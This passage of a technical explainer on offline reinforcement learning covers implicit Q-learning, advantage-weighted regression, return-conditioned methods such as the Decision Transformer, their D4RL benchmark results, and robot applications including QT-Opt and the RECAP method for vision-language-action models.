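The loss is smallest where $\tau(1-m) = (1-\tau)m$, which gives $m = \tau$. The learned value is 0.5 for $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.9 for $\tau = 0.9$. In state $k$ of the parcel example, with replies worth 1, 0.5 and 0, $\tau = 0.9$ gives about 0.86. The backup then passes 0.86 to the apology, and the voucher does not affect the result. IQL can therefore stitch episodes together without computing a maximum.

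IQL needs both $Q$ and $V$ because good results can come from luck as well as from good actions. If a single network fitted an upper expectile to the targets, it would give a high value to any action that once led to a good state by luck. In IQL, the ordinary squared loss for $Q$ averages over each action's random outcomes, and the lopsided loss for $V$ then favors the actions with better averages. The averaging still requires enough records of each action.

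Kostrikov and colleagues proved that, as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action that the behavior policy might take. But values of $\tau$ very close to 1 make training harder, and lower values give too little weight to rare successes. If a good action worth 1 makes up only 1% of the records in a state and the others are worth 0, then $\tau = 0.9$ gives a value of about 0.08, and even $\tau = 0.99$ gives only 0.5. IQL therefore depends on how often a good action appears in the data, as well as whether it appears at all.

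After learning the values, IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with each action's advantage. Other researchers later adapted IQL's losses to language models.

### Scores on the standard tests

Most comparisons of these methods use *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets from simulated control tasks. The software library *Minari* (2026) hosts 31 of these datasets, with data from planning programs, trained agents and people. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The averages below come from the results that Kostrikov and colleagues report. The locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots that run, walk or hop. In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal, and the data contain few or no complete good routes through the larger mazes.

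| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant Maze (6 datasets) | The two largest mazes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 52 | 17 | 0 | 10 min |
| Cloning of the best 10% of episodes | 74 | 22 | 3 | 10 min |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 | 0 | 20 min |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 15 | 80 min |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 44 | 20 min |

On the locomotion tasks, filtered cloning did almost as well as the three offline methods because these datasets contain many nearly optimal episodes. The differences are large in the mazes, which require stitching. TD3+BC failed in the largest mazes even though, like CQL and IQL, it carries values backward over many steps. Its cloning term, which pulls the policy toward every recorded action regardless of quality, may be too restrictive for data full of aimless wandering. In the CQL paper, Kumar and colleagues report similarly low scores for BEAR, between 0 and 8 on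 the four medium and large mazes and 4 on a mixture of expert and mediocre hopping, where plain cloning scored 112 and CQL 111. The BCQ paper predates D4RL, so it has no scores to compare.

CQL's advantage over cloning on human data did not hold up as well, because a weak baseline had made it look larger. CQL's developers reported that only CQL beat cloning on tasks in which a simulated hand learns from a few human demonstrations. On one of these tasks, handling a pen, they reported scores of 34 for cloning and 38 for the standard version of CQL. A year later, Kostrikov and colleagues reported 64 for cloning on the same task. Over all eight hand datasets, their totals were 105 for cloning, 94 for CQL and 118 for IQL.

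### What caution costs

All of these methods have settings that control how cautious they are, and a user with only a log cannot test different values by running the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.7$ for locomotion and 0.9 for the mazes. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that each of five changes to IQL's implementation, on its own, lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. One was setting $\tau$ too high, and another was not rescaling the rewards.

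Fujimoto and Gu found the same kind of sensitivity in CQL. Its code included several changes to the underlying online algorithm besides the penalty, such as a period of imitation before the main training, and removing these other changes sharply reduced performance on many tasks. They also found that policies trained offline, including those trained with TD3+BC, were erratic. A policy with a good average could fail badly in some episodes, and its average could depend on exactly when training stopped. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later improved TD3+BC by adding design choices from newer algorithms, which suggests that some of the progress attributed to new principles came from such choices.

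Too much caution also makes a learner undervalue actions for which the data contain good evidence. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) proposes a correction for CQL. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then the network's estimate. Their method averages over targets that follow the recorded episode for one step, two steps and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per step. Without the penalty, this would give the values of a mixed policy that follows the behavior policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Because these values already partly reflect the behavior policy, a milder penalty is enough. Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, and report better D4RL results than one-step methods over a wide range of $\alpha$. If $\lambda$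 is too large, however, the values mostly reflect the behavior policy.

Ni and colleagues object to caution on different grounds. They argue in a position paper that many offline policies now keep learning after deployment, and that a good action is hard to rediscover if offline training has left it with almost no probability. They would rather have offline training preserve some uncertain actions for the policy to try later. The argument does not apply to a policy that must work unchanged from its first day. Older results show that cautious training does not always prevent later improvement. When Kostrikov and colleagues let policies train online for a million steps after offline training, IQL's average over the six mazes rose from 62 to 79. CQL's average rose from 25 to 39, but its score in one medium maze fell from 23 to 0. CQL's starting average was only half its score in the table above,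 on the same six datasets, which is another sign of how much the details of a training run can matter.

### Long tasks and very large datasets

Pessimism addresses errors about untried actions, but Q-learning can also fail when the data cover every action. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would let existing methods solve much harder tasks. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, for four simulated robot problems, including rearranging eight cubes, solving button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They made the conditions favorable by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might require behavior outside the data. They also checked that the same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects, using data generated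 by the same scripts.

IQL and three other methods (a relative of TD3+BC, one based on contrastive learning, and a modern form of cloning) all failed completely on the eight-cube task, one of the four tested. Their scores often leveled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the method must carry values backward. Each backup copies the errors in the next state's estimate and adds its own. They isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock, a line of up to 4,096 states with two actions per state. The correct action moves the learner one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered both actions evenly, so there were no untried actions to overestimate.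 Ordinary Q-learning still did much worse as the lock grew longer. Its estimates matched their training targets about as well as a better-performing variant's did, but they were much further from the true values. The error grew with distance from the goal.

The variant used *n-step returns*, which add up $n$ recorded rewards before using the network's estimate:

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

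With $n = 64$, values propagate through a lock of 512 states in 8 backups instead of 512. On the robot tasks, this change alone greatly improved the method related to TD3+BC in many cases. The study also introduced SHARSA, which splits the policy in two. A cloned network proposes intermediate goals, a value function trained on n-step returns picks the best one, and a second cloned network chooses the actions to reach it. The selection step resembles BCQ's, but it chooses among goals instead of actions. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. The study did not test model-based methods.

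Longer returns reduce stitching. In the parcel example, a one-step target gives the apology to the furious customer a value of 1, because the best recorded reply in the next state is worth 1. A two-step target gives it a value of 0, because it follows that customer's own chat, which the clerk closed and the customer rated 0. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches. A user therefore has to choose $n$ based on the quality of the data as well as the length of the task.

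## Can supervised learning on scored data do the same job?

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns its values with backups but trains its policy by weighted imitation. Several other methods use supervised learning for nearly everything. Some imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by its score. Others give the network the score as an extra input and set it high when the policy is used. These methods are simpler to train than Q-learning, but many are poor at combining the good parts of different episodes, and some favor actions that scored well only by luck.

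### Weighting recorded actions

Researchers call the step that turns a learned value function into a policy *policy extraction*. The new policy should choose actions with a high advantage but stay close to the behavior policy, written $\pi_b$ here because $\beta$ has another use below. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two are in a given state:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

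It is zero if the policies agree and grows as $\pi$ shifts toward actions that $\pi_b$ rarely took. The goal is to find the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ to zero gives

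$$A(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - \beta - \alpha = 0.$$

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only affect the normalizing constant $Z(s)$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_b(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Take a state with three actions and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Action | $\pi_b$ | $A$ | $\exp(A/\beta)$ | Product | New probability |
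|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The expected advantage rises from 0 to about 0.36. Always taking action 3 would raise it to 0.9, but the penalty would be $0.5 \times \log 10 \approx 1.15$, which is more than the gain. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new policy takes action 3 about 99.9% of the time, while with $\beta = 5$ it hardly differs from the old one. An action that the behavior policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

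The formula contains $\pi_b$, which is usually unknown. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, avoid estimating it by fitting the network $\pi_\theta$ to recorded actions with the exponential as a weight:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The log contains each action about as often as $\pi_b$ chose it. In 100 records of the example state, action 1 occurs 60 times with a weight of 0.67, and action 3 occurs 10 times with a weight of 6.05. Their total weights, about 40 and 60, have the same ratio as the products in the table. Training is therefore behavior cloning with unequal weights. Filtered cloning is a cruder version in which every weight is 0 or 1.

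The derivation ignores the fact that a new policy reaches different states. Peng and colleagues accept this as an approximation that holds while the new policy stays close to the old one, which is another reason for the penalty.

### Where the weights come from

*Reward-weighted regression* (RWR), which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, puts the return in the exponent. The current policy collects episodes, a new policy imitates them with weights $\exp(R/\beta)$, and the cycle repeats. Using the return instead of the advantage doesn't change the relative weights of actions within a state, since subtracting $V(s)$ divides them all by the same number. But it gives much more weight to states with higher average returns. With $\beta = 0.5$, a state with an average return of 2 gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a state with an average return of 0, even if every action in it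 is equally good. A network of limited size will then mostly fit the states where returns are high regardless of the action.

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), from Peng and colleagues, subtracts the value $V$ from the return $R$. It fits $V$ to the returns in stored episodes, then trains the policy with weights $\exp((R - V)/\beta)$. Both steps are ordinary regression. AWR also reuses data from earlier policies, while RWR normally discards its data after each round. In online training on a simulated two-legged walker, AWR reached an average return of 5,813, compared with 406 for RWR. Removing either the subtraction or the old data made AWR noticeably worse.

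Very large weights can destabilize training, so AWR caps them. The cap also limits how far the policy can move. In the example above with $\beta = 0.1$, a cap of 20 would lower the probability of action 3 from 99.9% to 69%.

Peng and colleagues also ran AWR unchanged in the offline setting, on a million steps per task from simulated robots that had already learned to move. It matched or beat the policies that had produced the data and did about as well as the more complicated BCQ and BEAR. But the test favored imitation, because all the data for a task came from one trained policy. Plain cloning often beat standard online algorithms on the same data.

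AWR's advantages describe how good an action was when the behavior policy chose everything that followed. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC* (advantage-weighted actor-critic), keep the weighted imitation but train a Q-function for the *current* policy, using backups with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

As the policy improves, earlier actions that lead to its improved behavior gain value. But $a'$ comes from the network instead of the log, so it can be far from any recorded action, although the weighted imitation usually keeps it close.

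Nair and colleagues designed AWAC for policies that train offline and then keep learning online. In their tests on a simulated running robot, AWR learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a learned Q-function. BEAR started well but improved slowly online, apparently because its model of the behavior policy fit the data worse as new data was added to the old. AWAC doesn't need such a model. It learned to rotate a pen with a simulated hand after the equivalent of 20 minutes of practice, starting from 25 human demonstrations and 500 episodes from a cloned policy.

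### Requesting a high score

*Conditional training* keeps every episode and weights them equally. The network receives the episode's score as an extra input and learns which actions went with high scores and which with low ones. To use the trained network, someone enters a high score. Jürgen Schmidhuber and a team led by Rupesh Srivastava described *upside-down reinforcement learning* in 2019, so named because the network predicts actions from rewards instead of rewards from actions. Aviral Kumar and others proposed similar *reward-conditioned policies* in the same year. Both projects began with agents that still collected new data.

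Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea offline with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. They wrote each episode as a sequence

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1,\; \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2,\; \dots),$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the undiscounted return from step $t$, which they call the *return-to-go*. The network sees the most recent steps, up to 50 in the Atari tests, and learns to predict each action from everything before it. There is no value function and no backup. In the log of missing parcels, it would learn that a return-to-go of 1 goes with sending a replacement and a return-to-go of 0.5 with telling the customer to wait.

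To run the trained policy, an operator supplies a starting state and a target return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, so a target of 90 becomes 86 after a reward of 4. Chen and colleagues found that the returns their policies achieved rose and fell with the returns requested. In the game Seaquest, policies sometimes earned more than any recorded episode when asked to.

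When the network received only the current step, without the history, its score on Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the log produced an episode.

A transformer may not be necessary, though. *RvS* (reinforcement learning via supervised learning; Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a plain network with two hidden layers and no access to earlier steps. Each training example combines a random step from an episode with an outcome from later in the same episode, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and that outcome. The outcome is either the average future reward or a state that the episode later reached. In the second case, the user requests a goal, such as a position in a maze, instead of a score. An episode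 that missed its intended goal still shows how to reach the states it did visit.

This simple approach still needs tuning. Emmons and colleagues had to match the network's size to the task, and prediction error on held-out data was a poor guide to the returns. On one set of tasks, settings with nearly identical errors produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

### Two episodes that cross

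Suppose a log contains two episodes that start in state $S$ and both pass through state $M$:

| Episode | Action in $S$ | Reward | Action in $M$ | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | Left | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | Right | 1 | 1 |

The best policy goes left and then right, for a return of 2. Filtered cloning can't find it, because both episodes have the same score and the filter must keep both or neither. The clone goes left half the time in each state and earns 1 on average.

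A return-conditioned policy asked for a return of 1 also earns 1. If it goes left in $S$, it has already earned its 1, so the remaining request is 0, and in $M$ it takes the action that earns nothing. If asked for 2, the policy would earn 2 if it happened to go left first, but no episode in the log earned 2, so nothing makes left more likely than right. A Decision Transformer has an additional problem because it also conditions on the history, and every episode in its data that began with left continued with left.

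Q-learning works backward from $M$, where going right is worth 1. Going left in $S$ is therefore worth $1 + 1 = 2$, and going right is worth $0 + 1 = 1$.

Weighted imitation falls in between. With $\beta = 0.5$ and returns taken directly from the episodes, AWR learns to go right in $M$ about 88% of the time. In $S$, both actions have a return of 1, so it still chooses at random, and its expected return is 1.38. In AWAC, the Q-value of going left in $S$ reflects the improved behavior in $M$, so the policy also goes left in $S$ about 88% of the time, and its expected return is 1.76. A smaller $\beta$ raises the expected return close to 2 for AWAC but only to 1.5 for AWR. In practice, AWR mixes estimates from $V$ into its returns, which narrows the gap.

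With more data, some episodes might go left and then right by chance, and conditioning could find them. Chen and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on random walks through a small graph, and it produced shortest paths. But Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues conclude in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls poor stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers, and covers variants designed to improve stitching. One remedy replaces the recorded returns with learned values before training, which requires a value function again.

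### Lucky episodes

A return-conditioned policy also cannot distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. With unlimited data, it learns

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $g$ is the requested return. Like the exponential formula, this reweights the behavior policy. However, the weight depends on how often an action led to exactly the return $g$, and its average return plays no part.

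Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the consequences with small gambles. In one, with numbers added here for illustration, a player can take a certain 0.9 or a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The log contains both choices equally often. Only players who took the ticket earned 1, so a policy asked for 1 always takes the ticket and earns 0.1 on average. It would take the certain 0.9 if asked for 0.9, but the user would have to know to request that amount.

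In another gamble, no requested return produces the best policy. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The behavior policy took action 1 only 10% of the time. The two actions are equally common among the episodes that earned 1, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. That is better than the behavior policy's 0.18, but always taking action 1 would earn 0.9.

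AWR can make the same mistake when $\beta$ is small, because it weights each record by the return that actually followed. In the lottery example with $\beta = 0.02$, a winning ticket gets $e^{50}/e^{45} \approx 148$ times the weight of a guaranteed 0.9. One ticket in ten wins, so tickets as a group get about 15 times the weight, and the learned policy buys one 94% of the time. AWAC and IQL avoid this as long as their Q-functions correctly average over each action's outcomes.

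Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a positive result. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that an action has an unexpected outcome, and $\alpha$ the lowest probability, over starting states, that the behavior policy earns the requested return. If the program subtracts rewards from the request as it goes, the policy falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

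on average, where $H$ is the length of the episode. In a world without randomness, $\epsilon = 0$, and requesting the best possible return yields the best policy, provided that the behavior policy sometimes earned that return.

That proviso can require an enormous dataset. Their example is a deterministic task in which the better opening leads to a state where the behavior policy takes the rewarded action only 10% of the time. After the worse opening, it takes an action with a smaller reward 50% of the time. Moderate returns are therefore more common after the worse opening, so requesting a moderate return makes the policy choose that opening. Only a request above $H/2$ favors the better opening, and fewer than one episode in $10^{H/2}$ has a return that high, which is one in ten billion for a 20-step task. A method that uses backups needs only enough examples of each transition, although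 its guarantees assume that the network can represent the result of every backup.

Common benchmarks hardly test any of this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) observes that earlier offline work mostly used deterministic robot simulations and nearly deterministic Atari games. Good scores on them are weak evidence that a method will work for sales calls or medical treatment, where the same action can have very different results.

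Conditioning on something narrower than a score for the whole episode can help. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains robots with an estimated good-or-bad label for each moment.

### Results on the same datasets

Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer on D4RL's nine standard locomotion datasets, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL). They took CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an older version of the data. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6, so the Decision Transformer's lead disappeared. The table shows averages of the scores Emmons and colleagues list. The kitchen tasks use human demonstrations of a robot arm doing several jobs, such as opening a microwave.

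| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant Maze (6) | Kitchen (3) | Random locomotion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Filtered cloning | 74.0 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 2.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 19.8 | – | 3.9 |
| RvS, requesting a reward | 71.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| RvS, requesting a goal | – | 53.5 | 54.0 | – |
| CQL | 80.6 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 10.1 |

CQL's maze and kitchen scores are published figures. The rerun by Emmons and colleagues scored only 11.4 and 18.9 there.

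Requesting a goal worked much better than requesting a reward on the tasks that seem to need stitching. Emmons and colleagues suggest that positions help the network generalize, because routes to nearby places are similar. The goal version also had an advantage over CQL, since the user told it where the goal was, while CQL had to infer this from rewards. On data from random movement, the supervised methods learned almost nothing, and CQL did somewhat better.

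Requesting more reward did not raise the return smoothly either. In one dataset that mixed records from a mediocre walker and an expert, a request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The policy seemed to imitate one walker or the other, much as filtered cloning would. Emmons and colleagues chose the request separately for each task and leave open how to choose it without live trials.

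How well offline reinforcement learning handles sparse rewards depends partly on whether the current state and action predict them. Kumar and colleagues found that it can do significantly better than cloning when rewards are sparse. But when Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards in the hopping task until the last step, CQL's score on a mixture of expert and mediocre data fell from 111 to 9, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. The last reward in this test was the sum for the whole episode, which the final state and action do not determine, so a Q-function that sees only the current state can't predict it well. A maze that gives a reward at the exit doesn't have this problem.

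Accurate values do not guarantee a good policy either. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) varied the amount of data for different parts of training and found that either policy extraction or the policy's ability to generalize to new states often limited performance more than the value function did. It recommends extraction that follows the slope of the Q-function, as TD3+BC does, and using the value function to keep training the policy during deployment. Following the slope likely helps because weighted imitation uses only the values of recorded actions. If a log contains steering angles of 10 and 20 degrees and the Q-function peaks at 14, the weights can favor 10 over 20 but do not identify 14 as the best angle. Following the slope can find the peak, but it can also lead to a bad action if the Q-function is wrong. The later experiments by Park and colleagues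 on very long tasks show that learned values can also be the main problem.

### When filtered cloning is enough

Filtered cloning is enough if the log contains plenty of episodes that are as good as the user needs, start from the situations the policy will face, and have scores that reflect skill more than luck. The locomotion datasets largely meet these conditions, and on them filtered cloning scored within a point of the Decision Transformer.

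Cloning only the successful episodes can work even when they are a small minority of the data. Chen and colleagues tested a grid game in which the player must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 10,000 random episodes contained about 310 successes. A policy cloned from those successes alone won 95.1% of its games, while the Decision Transformer won 94.6% and CQL won 13.3%. With a tenth of the data, or about 31 successes, the cloned policy still won 69.9%.

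On small Atari logs, by contrast, filtering discarded too much data. With a log of 500,000 steps of Pong, cloning the best 10% scored 2.5, cloning the whole log scored 85.2, and the Decision Transformer scored 106.1. Weak episodes still contain information about how the game responds to the joystick, and conditional training can use them without copying their results.

The cut-off matters a lot on the kitchen data. In one dataset, every demonstration completes all the jobs. Cloning all of it scored 65, but cloning the top 10% scored 4, because the filter removed good data. In another, only some demonstrations do the required jobs in order, and the same filter raised the score from 38 to 66. The cut-off also matters in the mazes. Cloning the best 10% of episodes had almost always failed on the two largest, but when Emmons and colleagues kept every successful episode, filtered cloning scored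 31, between CQL and IQL. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies.

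## What has offline reinforcement learning done for robots?

Offline reinforcement learning has taught robots to grasp unfamiliar objects from logged attempts alone. It has also made large pretrained robot models faster and more reliable at tasks such as folding laundry and making coffee. In most of the strongest results, however, the robots collected new data between training runs.

Robot control shaped the field because live trials are slow, wear out hardware and can do damage, while every demonstration and failed attempt leaves a log that later projects can use. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that laboratories usually collect these logs under safe, controlled conditions, often with people operating the robots.

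### From fitted Q-iteration to grasping

An early way to learn from stored transitions was *fitted Q-iteration*. It computes a target for every transition in the log, fits a regression model to all the targets at once, and uses the fitted model to compute the next targets. Ernst and colleagues, who developed the method, used decision trees as the model. Martin Riedmiller published a version with a neural network in 2005. If a program updates a network after every step, a correction for one state can spoil the values of others. Riedmiller's version largely prevents this by refitting the network to the whole log on each pass. In simulation, it learned to balance a pole from a few hundred short episodes of random pushes.

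Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal developed reward-weighted regression for robot arms. They wanted to learn the joint commands that move an arm's hand along a desired path, but trying random commands could damage the arm. Their method imitates commands the arm has already carried out, so the policy changes smoothly instead of jumping to untested movements.

In 2018, Dmitry Kalashnikov and others at Google applied Q-learning to real robots on a much larger scale with a system called QT-Opt. Seven robot arms made some 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over about four months. The first attempts came from a scripted routine that usually failed, and later ones came from earlier versions of the learned policy. QT-Opt's Q-network takes a camera image and a proposed gripper movement and estimates how likely the robot is to end up holding an object. To choose a movement, the program scores 64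 random candidates, samples 64 more around the best six, and picks the best of those.

QT-Opt, trained on the log alone, picked up objects it had never seen in 87% of attempts. After another 28,000 live attempts, it succeeded 96% of the time. The new attempts added only about 5% to the data, but failures fell by about two-thirds. QT-Opt did not penalize untried actions. It probably worked without a penalty because earlier versions of the same policy had collected much of the log, which gave the log good coverage.

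### Hand-drawn rewards and a test against cloning

A robot can check whether its gripper is holding something, but success is harder to measure in most tasks. In reward sketching, the clearest example of learning from annotated demonstrations, Cabi and colleagues had people draw reward curves by hand. A real robot arm learned to stack blocks and handle cloth this way.

Offline reinforcement learning is only worth the extra effort if it produces a better policy than cloning. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* compared cloning with three offline methods, including AWAC and IQL, on four tabletop tasks, using more than 6,500 episodes recorded over about 800 hours of robot time. With data from the task itself, cloning did as well as or better than most of the offline methods. The offline methods were more useful when the data also included related tasks, or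 when the robot had to handle situations with few recorded examples.

### Vision-language-action models

The robots in these projects each learned a few tasks. To build a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), engineers take a network that already connects images with text and continue training it on robot recordings until it can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these recordings show people steering robots by remote control, and the model imitates their control of the robots.

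According to *π*0.6* (2025), a blog post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, it isn't hard to get such a model to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. One reason is that small errors compound, as they do in other cloned policies. Imitation also limits the robot to roughly the speed of the people it copies.

In *$\pi^*_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the company's remedy, RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They applied it to a VLA named $\pi_{0.6}$ and called the result $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The model combines a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters with a network of 860 million parameters that generates movements. It first writes the next subtask, such as picking up a cup, and then outputs 50 joint and gripper commands per second.

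### How RECAP labels good actions

RECAP trains a value function alongside the policy. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the episode succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. In a successful episode, the return is therefore minus the number of steps left. The researchers rescale the values for each task to between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.

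The value network divides this range into 201 bins and predicts the probability that the return falls into each one. $V$ is the average over the bins, weighted by these probabilities. The network learns from the returns of the recorded episodes, without backups, so it never has to estimate the value of an untried action.

The advantage compares the value at two moments in the same episode:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

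Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, including its instruction. During training on a specific task, $N$ is 50, or about a second of movement. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is expected to need 3,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it is expected to need 2,900. Before rescaling, the advantage is $-50 - 2{,}900 + 3{,}000 = +50$, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the expected pace. If it instead drops a sleeve and is then expected to need 3,100 steps, the advantage is −150.

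RECAP reduces this number to a label, which is positive if the action's advantage exceeds a cut-off for the task and negative otherwise. The policy receives the label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it generates a movement. When the robot is at work, the label is always positive. This is conditional training with a score for each action instead of one for the whole episode.

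During training, RECAP leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the network also learns how the robots behaved overall. An operator can then exaggerate the difference between labeled and unlabeled behavior:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{w}$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $I$ is the positive label. With $w = 1$, the formula reduces to the policy that receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues mostly used this setting because high values of $w$ can make movements too aggressive.

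They relied on the cut-off instead. In the three-action state from the earlier example of weighted imitation, the data contain the actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, with advantages of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. If the top 40% of the data count as positive, the policy takes the second action 75% of the time and the third 25% of the time, for an average advantage of 0.30. Raising $w$ changes nothing, because both actions have the same label. If only the top 10% count as positive, the policy always takes the third action, for an average advantage of 0.9. However, a stricter cut-off leaves fewer positive examples, and a larger share of them may be positive only because of errors in the value function.

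In pretraining, about 30% of the demonstration data were positive. For the robots' own attempts, the share was usually about 40%. Amin and colleagues lowered it to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly.

### Training in rounds

RECAP begins with purely offline training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. The researchers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task, labeling every action positive. This is equivalent to plain cloning, and it worked slightly better than using the computed labels.

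Next, robots attempt the task. People mark each episode as a success or failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP labels the operator's corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well. The researchers add the new episodes to the task's data and retrain both networks, starting from the pretrained versions each time to help keep the policy from drifting over several rounds. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the project alternates between offline training and data collection.

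Amin and colleagues tested the method on a stationary robot with two arms and three cameras. They measured the success rate and the *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policies with policies that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned on demonstrations.

| Task and time limit | Newly collected episodes | Throughput | Success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
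| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Up about 50% | Above 90% success |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, but success lower than on the other tasks |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, above 90% success |
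| Box assembly, 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | About doubled | About 90% success at folding and at labeling the box |

The company's blog post claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. But the failure rate only halved and the final success rate was above 90%, so the policy would have started at about 80%, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

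In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. These runs show that the policies can work for long periods, but such demonstrations don't replace the measured trials.

### How much came from new data?

A model trained with offline reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned on demonstrations did better than one with only supervised training. But throughput for varied laundry and espresso doubled only later, with data that the robots collected on the task. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of new data and doubled after the second.

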